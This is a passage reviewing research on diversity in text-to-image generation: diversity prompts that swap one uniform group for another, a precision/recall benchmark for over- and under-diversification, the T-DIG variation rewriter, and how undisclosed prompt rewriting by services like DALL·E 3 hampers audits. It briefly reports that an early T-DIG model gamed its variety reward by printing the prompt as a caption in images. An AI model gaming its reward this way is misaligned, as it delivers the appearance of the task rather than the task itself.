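Telling a model to show diverse people can produce a different group that is just as uniform. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, added such instructions to prompts for five occupations and generated ten images with each version. They wrote the instructions themselves, so they tested fixed wording rather than a language-model rewriter. The table shows some of the largest changes and two that were more balanced. The racial shares exclude people outside the three listed groups.

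| Generator and occupation | Women, before and after | Asian / Black / white, before | Asian / Black / white, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0%, 100% | 10 / 0 / 90% | 60 / 40 / 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, nurse | 100%, 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 100 / 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, teacher | 100%, 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, software engineer | 0%, 43% | 30 / 0 / 70% | 33 / 33 / 33% |
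| DALL·E 3, CEO | 70%, 100% | 80 / 10 / 10% | 40 / 20 / 40% |

The instruction changed SDXL Turbo's nurses from all white to all Black without adding any racial variety. Ten images are too few for precise percentages, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance. The model generates each image separately, so it can follow an instruction to show an underrepresented group by showing the same group every time.

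*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) measures both too little diversity and too much. Its benchmark has 20 prompts that leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", 20 that fix gender, such as "pope", and 20 that fix race, such as "Maasai person". The two main scores are

precision = correct labels / labels that appear

recall = correct labels / labels that should appear

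For gender, a set of farmer images that shows only men has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, because women are missing. A set of pope images that shows both men and women has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1.

Most of the generators had high precision but poor recall. Adobe Firefly had the best recall of the models tested, but it more often changed characteristics that the prompt specified. Of several corrections tried on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the best used a language model to identify which attributes the prompt left open and then add suitable ones to the text. Adding random gender and race terms during sampling caused errors similar to Firefly's.

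This supports FairPro's idea that a rewriter should consider each request separately. But the benchmark scores only gender and race, so a Maasai person in a business suit and one in an exaggerated costume would both count as correct.

### Letting the user choose what varies

Some of these errors occur because the rewriter has to guess what the user wants to vary. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets users request a particular kind of variation, such as different clothes or camera angles. A language model then writes prompts that differ in that respect, and the image generator stays unchanged.

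The researchers trained the language model with rewards for the whole set. Its main reward is a rescaled Vendi score for the requested kind of variation:

D = (Vendi score − 1) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of images. Penalties discourage prompts that are too long, pictures that stray from the original request, and low scores from a model of human preferences. These penalties were necessary because, with the variety reward alone, the pictures largely stopped matching the prompt, and an early version learned to print the user's prompt as a caption inside the image.

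All the images in a T-DIG set start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the text. In Qwen-Image, D rose from 0.12 with ordinary sampling to 0.38 with T-DIG. For sets of four, that means going from about 1.4 effectively different images to 2.1. An untrained language model with the same instructions reached 0.27, so asking for a varied set of prompts accounted for more than half of the gain.

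The method also works with closed generators. On 50 prompts, it increased D by 0.27 in GPT Image 2, compared with 0.19 when GPT-5.5 wrote the varied prompts. It works less well when the generator can't follow the text, and camera angles, for example, didn't change consistently.

For "an Indian person", a user could ask for different ages, jobs and clothes, which would probably make the images less uniform. Asking for different ethnicities is riskier because the reward favours visible differences, so four people in national costumes might score higher than four people in similar office clothes. Khanuja and colleagues warn that users could request stereotyped depictions, but they didn't test how often their method adds stereotypes that users haven't requested.

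### What systems disclose about rewriting

Open systems are the easiest to inspect. Anyone can read, remove or replace the default instructions for SANA, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2. FLUX.2 also has a separate option to expand the user's prompt before generation.

Closed services may describe rewriting only in general terms, as OpenAI does for the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. This doesn't tell users what the service added to their request. When DALL·E 3 was current, developers on OpenAI's forum raised this problem in *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*. One had discovered by accident that the service was adding ethnicities to prompts, and wanted OpenAI to disclose this so that customers could decide whether to use it.

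Unless a service returns the final prompt with the picture, an auditor who finds 99 turbans also can't tell whether the rewriter added turbans to the prompt. Peinl tested only open generators because closed ones often rewrite prompts already. Barve and colleagues included DALL·E 3, so their "original" prompts may have passed through OpenAI's rewriter before reaching the image model.
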